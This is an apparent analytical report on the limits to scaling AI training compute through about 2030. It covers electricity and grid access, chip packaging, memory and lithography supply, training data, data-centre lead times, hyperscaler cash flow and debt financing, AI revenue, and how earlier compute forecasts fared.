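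No planned site could power a 5.6-gigawatt training run by itself. The three largest could together, but they serve different companies. OpenAI's Stargate sites should exceed 9 gigawatts in total by 2029, so OpenAI could do the run if it used about 60% of that capacity to train a single model.

The main difficulty in the United States is connecting to the grid. Before a new power plant or data centre connects, the grid operator has to study how it will change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* reports that the median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Equipment is also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years. It also finds that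 nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation.

Many developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* lists Stargate and Meta's Hyperion among the projects that use gas turbines, which are fairly cheap, quick to install and able to run all day. The 2024 study put the construction cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and building, so the plant capacity to supply it costs about $1,500, or 5% of the chip's $30,000 price. An AI company can therefore pay twice the usual price for a power plant without adding much to its total costs.

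Money doesn't remove every obstacle. Turbine orders are backlogged, according to Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially*, and The Information reports that a full gas pipeline hindered one American data centre project.

A cheaper option is to use the existing grid more fully. Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves much of the capacity idle at other times. According to a Duke University report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, about 100 gigawatts of new data centres could connect without new power plants or grid upgrades. This works only if the data centres cut their consumption at peak times, which owners of expensive chips may resist.

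Construction workers could also run short. The Stargate site in Abilene employs more than 5,000 people for 1.2 gigawatts, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that 100 gigawatts would take 417,000 at the same ratio. That is just over half the number of electricians in the country (800,000), though many of the workers have other trades. The calculation also assumes that companies build all 100 gigawatts at once. If crews moved from one site to the next, fewer people could do the same work.

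### Packaging, memory and lithography

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

The study correctly predicted that packaging and HBM would limit production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to 80–85%.

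HBM then became scarce, and by the second half of 2025 the four companies were using almost all of it. Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as an H100, but only about 2.5 times the computing power. According to Epoch AI, HBM's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

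Logic was easier to get because AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and their designers could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Getting more wafers will become harder as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of that process's capacity.

Despite these shortages, total output has grown about as fast as the study projected. The study assumed 30% to 100% more chips each year, each 44% faster than the previous year's, so computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The measured rate since 2024 has been 2.5× a year. The stock was about 32 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so at that rate it would pass 100 million in late 2027. A developer with a fifth of those chips could then complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about five months, if all of them were installed and free for training.

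Developers have used a far smaller share of the chip stock for a single training run than the study assumed. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips are about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8% of the mid-2026 stock, compared with the study's assumption of about 26% for the largest run. At present, the size of a run depends much more on how companies divide their chips among training, experiments and customers than on how many chips exist.

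A limit further ahead is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that these machines will be the tightest constraint by 2028 or 2029. By his estimate, the chips for one gigawatt of Rubin capacity take about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and all the wafers together need about 2 million passes. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so a gigawatt a year takes

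2,000,000 / (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) = 3.4 machines

which Patel rounds up to 3.5. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and might make slightly over 100 by 2030, when about 700 would be in use. They could produce chips for 200 gigawatts a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, about a quarter of that total.

Lithography will therefore limit growth only if several companies each want to build on Altman's scale. Patel's ceiling could be too low, because he ignores improvements in the machines' speed, or too high, because some machines will still be needed to make chips for phones and PCs. He is more convincing on why ASML can't expand quickly. It depends on thousands of specialized suppliers, such as Carl Zeiss for the mirrors, and few have planned for that much demand.

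Two possible substitutes have serious drawbacks. Older factories can make chips without EUV machines, but a model would have to be split across more of these chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Ordinary memory holds three to four times as many bits per wafer as HBM, but in the same space along the edge of a chip it delivers at most 128 gigabytes a second, compared with 2,500 for HBM. The chip would therefore spend most of its time waiting for data.

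### How much text is left

The 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web are an upper limit on the text worth training on. Epoch AI's estimate already excludes duplicates, but much of the remaining text is of poor quality. Filtering removed about 85% of the tokens collected for FineWeb, a public training dataset. If developers discarded the same share of the whole web, they would keep 75 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of only 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than twice GPT-6 Astra's total. Ten passes over that text would raise the count to 750 trillion tokens and the limit to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but a model usually learns less from later passes than it would from new text.

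A model trained with GPT-6 Astra's compute at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 56 trillion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the actual token count, and part of the compute went to post-training, but the estimate suggests that good new text is already getting scarce for the largest models. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out between about 2027 and 2029.

Synthetic data, which AI models write, could extend the supply. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a developer can have a model write many programs, run tests on them and train only on those that pass. Epoch AI estimated that a model could produce data good enough to train a successor with ten times its training compute if it used ten times the usual compute on each answer. Producing the data would then take about as much compute as training on it, so the total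 would double. However, models trained too heavily on their own output can get worse, and flawed checks can let bad examples through.

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text in a similar way, because a model can make many attempts at one problem. This helps only if the training creates new abilities. *Slowdown After 2028* reports signs that it mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Benchmark scores have risen faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024, which is evidence against a strong version of that view, though the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check.

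Data supply is therefore the most uncertain of the four constraints, and the one developers can most easily relax with more compute.

### Signals between chips and between sites

Three months after the feasibility study, Erdil (2024) identified a much lower limit of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, beyond which chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Erdil put the latency limit at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, within the study's range. The data-movement limit is 21 times GPT-6 Astra's compute, or about two years of growth at 4× to 5× a year.

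Larger batches would ease both limits, because the chips could do more work between updates, but the benefit shrinks beyond a certain size. Epoch AI assumed a batch size of 60 million tokens based on a rumour about GPT-4. Leading developers rarely publish their batch sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much further batches can usefully grow. Better connections between chips have also helped. Nvidia's H100 servers linked eight chips at full speed, while its Grace Blackwell racks link 72, which means fewer slow exchanges between servers.

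Developers already train models across several sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were both trained on multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which the sites combine their results after each batch, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains.

The distance between sites adds little delay to training. Signals would take about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop connecting major American sites, and each update needs two trips around the loop. A 300-day training run would still have time for about 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

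The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending one update through a single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many switches and fibres in parallel raises the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI has analysed a 10-gigawatt run split among about a dozen sites. It expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, since keeping the chips together is simpler. Spreading a run out mainly helps with power, because it does not reduce the delays within each site.

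### Two years for a gigawatt

Even when power and chips are available, a large data centre takes time to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt, and two years is a reasonable middle estimate. Construction counts as started when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun, so the range excludes the time spent finding a site and arranging power. The 1 gigawatt covers the whole facility and, after cooling and other losses, supports only about 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts of computing equipment.

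Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that longer lead times will slow the growth of AI companies' computing power. Lead time here means the time from planning a new model to releasing it, and it lengthens as investment grows because each step up in scale requires something that takes longer to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
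|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The argument also depends on how investors behave. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and a mistake on that scale could cost trillions of dollars. Investors will therefore prefer to fund a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and wait to see what the resulting models earn before funding the next. Longer lead times make each wait longer, and Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

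OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2× a year. A tenfold increase at that rate takes 2.9 years. If longer lead times add a year to that, growth falls to 1.8× a year. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 at the original rate, but that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The largest training runs could keep growing for a year or two after the slowdown began, because developers could give them a larger share of their chips.

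Investors might not have to wait for each model's release if benchmarks became better at predicting how much the model would earn. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money. Epoch AI accepts that the added delay could be as short as four months per tenfold increase, but still expects growth to slow.

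The evidence from 2026 so far doesn't show the predicted slowdown. OpenAI expected its compute spending to roughly triple in 2026, faster than the earlier 2.2× growth. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that Hyperion would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to reach 1.6 gigawatts in 2028. Keeping up will be harder when companies need new chip factories, which take longer to build than data centres and can't open one building at a time.

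A slowdown could also delay improvements in what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI agents can complete half the time. In the model, task length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028, agents would complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that discovering better algorithms depends only on compute for experiments, so it leaves out any speedup from AI systems doing research.

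### Power or chips first

Several organisations still consider power the main constraint. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Goldman Sachs has warned that the grid could severely limit the industry's growth, according to Fortune (2025).

PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's earlier view that companies could probably get enough chips and capital but might run short of power. In December 2025, however, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Patel says power and data centres were a major constraint for a time, but the shortage has moved back to chips because chip factories take two to three years to build, while some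 data centres take as little as eight months.

CSIS and Patel disagree partly because CSIS is concerned with how much computing power the United States can host, while Patel is estimating how much the world can produce. A late transformer can delay one site without reducing the number of chips made, since the owner can install them elsewhere, but a shortage of HBM reduces the total supply for everyone.

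In China, the supply of chips limits AI computing more than the supply of electricity does. Rui Ma, an analyst who toured the country's AI centres in 2025, found that people there took the supply of energy for granted. Yet China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, largely because American export rules and limited domestic production restrict its supply of chips.

If power were a tighter constraint than chips worldwide, unused chips would pile up and their makers would struggle to sell more. Between 20% and 40% of computing power was not yet running at the end of 2025, but normal installation times could account for that. Microsoft's late data centres suggest that buildings and power are holding back some buyers. HBM makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, which is stronger evidence that memory limits the world total for now. A longer shortage is more likely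 to come from chips than from power, because a developer can install gas turbines or move to another state in about two years, while a new advanced chip factory takes four or five years to build.

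## Judging whether the money can keep up

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent more on capital expenditure than their operations brought in. Lenders and shareholders are covering the difference and can probably keep doing so for the next year or two. Beyond that, the size of the world economy becomes a limit. If global AI computing power grew 4× a year from 2027, by 2030 it would cost 14% to 21% of world output.

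### Cash in and cash out

Operating cash flow is what a business collects from customers minus what it pays for staff, supplies, taxes and other running costs. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash spent on buildings and equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares.

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five companies' quarterly filings since GPT-4's release. Capex was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if both trends continued. Starting the cash-flow trend at different dates gave results ranging from the second quarter to the fourth.

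The projection was right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports capex of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion for the nine months to September. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. A surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier had become a deficit of $14 billion. The deficit arose in the third quarter, when the four companies in the table had a combined deficit of $26.1 billion. The table compares Epoch AI's crossing dates for each company with the quarterly results reported by 鲍.

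| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The projected dates for individual companies were less accurate. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's turned negative a year early. Unusual costs explain part of this. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine in the third quarter, and without the fine its deficit would have been $3.9 billion. It also built up a stock of TPUs to sell.

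A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Google spent about 65% of its $51.4 billion of third-quarter capex on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, so that equipment will reduce its profit by about $5.6 billion a year. All five companies remain profitable, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. But their annual equipment costs will keep rising for several years even if capex stops growing.

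The companies have already cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, and Alphabet has bought back no shares in 2026. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by taking on debt. In October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US dollar bonds since 2017, although cash from its operations still covers its capital spending.

Meta's savings would not last long at its planned rate of spending. It has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), enough to cover a deficit the size of the third quarter's every quarter for almost ten years. But to meet its 2026 capex guidance, Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operating cash flow stayed at $32.8 billion, the deficit would be $16 billion to $26 billion, and at that rate its savings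 would last three to five quarters.

The gap will probably widen in 2027. The Next Web (2026) cites Reuters figures showing the five companies' capex rising by about $534 billion from 2025 to 2027, while their operating cash flow rises by roughly $340 billion. The credit rating agency S&P expects a group of six companies, which also includes SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Its forecasts generally assume that revenue growth speeds up and capex growth slows from 2028, according to S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). The expected recovery therefore depends partly on the companies increasing their capex more slowly.

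### How Anthropic financed $34.5 billion of chips

AI developers have much less cash than the hyperscalers, so their growth depends more on outside financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the largest test of this dependence so far, a June 2026 deal that gives Anthropic more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs.

A company set up for this deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips in stages as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. Apollo's structured-finance arm also put in $0.8 billion as the company's owner, according to 张, in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*.

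Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, guarantees most of the debt. The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different protection.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Before B | Yes |
| A2, sold to insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
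| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted when $20 billion of A debt and $3 billion of B debt remained, and the chips sold for $12 billion. The A lenders would receive the $12 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $8 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the chips sold for $22 billion, the A lenders would be repaid in full, the B lenders would recover $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. Broadcom's total liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion and shrinks as Anthropic pays off the debt.

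The B lenders charge more because they depend on Anthropic's payments and on the resale value of the chips. Semafor likens such a guarantee to parents co-signing the lease on a first apartment. Anthropic had no credit rating and had never offered bonds to investors. If the A2 lenders had also charged 8.5%, interest on their $24 billion would have cost up to $660 million more a year. The guarantee is worth at most that much on this tranche, because A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid first.

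The payments look affordable at Anthropic's current size. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest costs roughly $8.2 billion a year, about a fifth of what Anthropic now spends on compute. When Anthropic announced the $50 billion construction plan that this deal supports, in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, so the lenders were betting on growth.

The buildings have similar financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Another company, Fluidstack, will rent the buildings and provide the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the debt pays 7.75% interest despite Google's support, probably because lenders also face the risk of construction delays.

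Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute. Investors lent nearly $50 billion to support Anthropic, a young company, and $4.5 billion of that had no supplier's guarantee. But one successful borrower is limited evidence, particularly when 87% of the chip debt relies on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's.

### When suppliers guarantee their customers

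A supplier's guarantee is most likely to be called on when the supplier can least afford it. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might stop paying just as used chips lost value and Broadcom's own sales declined. Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in May 2026. Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order* quotes S&P calling Broadcom's guarantee a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on its credit.

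Broadcom can manage one deal of this size, but it plans many more. Broadcom (2026) announced that the arrangement should support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028, which could involve $700 billion of chip purchases. In a stress test by Bank of America, Broadcom's debt rises from about 0.9 times its annual earnings to about 3 times by the end of 2028. The bank lowered its recommendation on Broadcom's debt to neutral but judged that the guarantees alone would not undermine the company's credit, according to Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*.

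Broadcom has since taken on more direct risk as a lender, because its own money is at stake from the start, whereas a guarantor pays only after a default. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic warns in its share-sale filing of potential conflicts of interest from the loan. The loan is weaker evidence of outside investors' confidence, because Broadcom profits from the chips it helps Anthropic obtain.

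Some investors turned down the June deal because the borrower would draw the money in stages, which lowered their effective return. Some bidders could not see Anthropic's accounts before the company formally applied to list its shares. Other participants had several interests at once. Alphabet owns about 14% of Anthropic and competes with it, while Morgan Stanley advised Broadcom, arranged the deal and lent money to investors taking part.

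Central banks worry about how such deals are connected. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market could spread to others. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases that have not started, exceed $4 trillion. That is about five and a half years of the five companies' operating cash flow at the 2026 rate, though many of the payments are due much later.

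Epoch AI and the Bank of England can both be right, because Epoch AI asks whether money is available now and the Bank asks what would happen if investors lost confidence. Conventional debt is still low. The rating agency KBRA finds that debt and leases are below 1.5 times annual earnings at six of seven large AI infrastructure companies, but says their growing commitments leave them less room to respond to trouble. Confidence can change quickly. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value before prices partly recovered.

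Smaller companies may find money harder to get. A sponsored article on The Information calls capital the real bottleneck in AI, but the executives from three cloud companies whose panel it covers were less categorical. Charles Fisher of Lambda said that some lenders hesitate because chips wear out much sooner than cable networks, but that the problem can be timing more than a lack of capital. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that money is always available for projects with creditworthy customers. Any shortage would therefore mainly affect companies without such a customer or a guarantor.

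### Taking a larger share of existing compute

Leading developers can grow faster than the AI industry for a while by using chips that would otherwise have gone to others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, advertising and recommendation systems, and scientific and image models.

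OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. A developer can also add capacity by renting chips from a rival. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

This faster growth has to end when the developers run out of other users' chips. The time until then is

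years = ln(1 / starting share) / ln(developers' growth factor / world growth factor)

If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and grew 4× a year while the world's stock grew 3×, their share would reach 100% after ln 5 / ln(4/3) ≈ 5.6 years. The table repeats the calculation with the more recent world growth rate of 2.6× and with a starting share of 45% for all five developers.

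| Developers growing 4× a year | Starting share | All compute used, world growth 3× | All compute used, world growth 2.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | Mid-2031 | Autumn 2029 |
| All five | 45% | Autumn 2028 | Late 2027 |

In practice, the leading developers would reach the limits earlier, because banks, advertisers and smaller AI companies would keep some of their chips. After that, the leading developers' supply could grow only as fast as the world's total, unless companies built many more chips.

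### What 4× growth would cost

If the chips added each year provide 4× as much computing power as those added the year before, and each dollar buys 1.3× to 1.5× as much, spending has to grow about 2.7× to 3.1× a year (4 / 1.5 to 4 / 1.3). The table starts from spending of $1 trillion in 2027 and assumes world output of $120 trillion that year, growing 5% a year including inflation.

| Year | Spending needed | Share of world output |
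|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2.7–3.1 trillion | 2.1–2.4% |
| 2029 | $7.1–9.5 trillion | 5.4–7.2% |
| 2030 | $19–29 trillion | 14–21% |
| 2031 | $51–90 trillion | 35–61% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in buildings, machines and other long-lasting assets. By 2030, AI would need more than half of that investment. Epoch AI points out that companies could sustain such spending only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Doubling or halving the starting sum would shift the date at which spending reaches its limit by less than a year.

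Analysts' forecasts collected by Vanguard put hyperscaler capex at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030, when 4× growth would require at least 16 times as much. Analysts have underestimated capex before, however. If it kept growing 1.7× a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, or 3.5% of world output. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, that growth in spending would let sales of computing power keep growing at their present 2.5× a year.

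Progress would continue even if spending levelled off, because the same budget would buy 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

### AI revenue

In the long run, only revenue from customers can support this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. A run rate converts recent revenue to a yearly amount, so a company that earned $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion.

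| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

The companies' revenue has far exceeded their own hopes. The Information described an earlier projection of $85 billion in combined revenue by 2027 as optimistic. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 that many more customers were willing to pay for them, as happened with chatbots when ChatGPT came out three years earlier. If so, growth may slow until models pass another such threshold. There are weak signs that growth has begun to slow, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

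The total slightly overstates what the two developers keep, because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys its models through Amazon's cloud, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. Despite this revenue, The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that the two companies together were using up more than $30 billion of cash a year.

The big cloud companies are growing quickly too. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Some of this revenue overlaps with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay cloud companies out of what their own customers pay them.

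### How much revenue would be enough

Dubach (2026), in *AI Capex Arms Race*, cites an estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that AI companies need $600 billion of revenue a year to justify their infrastructure, compared with the $50 billion to $100 billion they were earning. Revenue has since caught up somewhat. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. But capex has also grown, so Cahn's target is out of date.

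The revenue needed can be worked out from the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If 65% of the construction cost is equipment that lasts six years and the rest lasts 20, the owner has to recover $4.1 billion a year for the equipment and $0.7 billion for the buildings. A 10% return on half the construction cost, the average amount not yet recovered, adds $1.9 billion:

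4.1 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.9 = $7.6 billion a year

A data centre needs to earn 20% of its construction cost each year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will have spent about $860 billion on AI in 2025 and 2026, so their data centres need to earn about $170 billion a year. Developers also have other costs. If they can spend 70% of their revenue on compute, customers have to pay them about $245 billion a year, somewhat more than the present market.

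If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 and three-quarters of it is for AI, the revenue needed rises to about $460 billion a year, 2.3 times the level of August 2026. This calculation leaves out what other companies build, which would raise the figure, and the extra advertising that Meta and Google sell with the help of AI, which would lower it.

How long the chips last matters most. If servers lasted three years instead of six, each gigawatt would have to earn $11.7 billion a year, over 50% more. Robbins says that Nvidia's V100s and A100s, released in 2017 and 2020, still earn good returns, and the rise in chip rental prices in 2026 supports his claim. But old chips hold their value best during a shortage, so a glut would be a much harder test of whether they keep it.

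### Bubble or not

In a bubble, people invest because they expect prices to keep rising, and lose money when revenue falls short. Those who call AI investment a bubble cite the companies' negative cash flow, suppliers that fund their own customers, and revenue that comes mostly through two loss-making developers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) found that American share valuations were close to their highest since the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s.

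Customers are using the capacity as fast as companies can install it, and the largest investors are profitable. Microsoft has $677 billion of signed contracts that it has not yet booked as revenue. Such contracts are reliable only if customers can meet their commitments, and Anthropic and OpenAI need continued growth to meet theirs. Most of today's investment would pay off if AI revenue doubled again by 2028, but much of it would not if revenue levelled off in 2027.

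Share prices show how unsure investors are. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan nevertheless told clients that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]".

Railways and telecoms show that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. Railway construction took about 7% of Britain's national output at its peak in 1847. Many shareholders lost heavily when share prices collapsed, but the lines stayed in use. AI capex is approaching 3% of American output. On the path of 4× growth, it would reach about 7% of world output in about 2029.

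The telecoms boom of the late 1990s was financed more like the AI boom. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone companies money to buy their equipment. When those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales. Much of the optical fibre they had helped to pay for carried no traffic for years, whereas AI chips are in short supply today. The fibre was still useful when demand caught up, but AI servers would be obsolete after a similar wait. Only the buildings and power connections would keep much of their value.

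## Projecting the trends, and how earlier projections fared

If the largest training run keeps growing at 2.5× to 5× a year, it will use between 5 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. Earlier projections have a mixed record. A trend that OpenAI published in 2018 implied over 4,000 times too much compute for 2023, while a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra came within 20% of the largest known run of 2025.

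### The 3.4-month doubling

When OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, it thought the trend could last several more years. The hardware for the largest runs had cost only a few million dollars, start-ups were designing AI chips, and companies could move chips from inference to training. OpenAI said it was very uncertain, but Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing kinds of hardware.

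AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the estimates of the time. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, so the trend predicts

1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(65/3.4) = 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The doubtful estimate for AlphaGo Zero doesn't explain the overestimate, because a projection that starts from Google's GNMT instead is still 2,700 times too high.

Projecting from the flat period that followed would also have been a mistake. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimated in 2021 that returning to the trend would take a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Two years later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used almost 70 times GPT-3's compute and cost about $40 million to train.

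### When the money would run out

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford the 2018 trend. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, and its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. From a starting cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the time left was

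years = (1.1 to 1.4) × log₁₀(spending limit / $10 million)

Carey set the limit for companies at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. He set the US government's at $200 billion, or 1% of national output, about what the Manhattan Project had cost at its peak. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper could add three or four years, so the trend could last at most ten years.

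The calculation uses the number of years per tenfold increase where it should use the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this small error brings the limits forward by three to six months.

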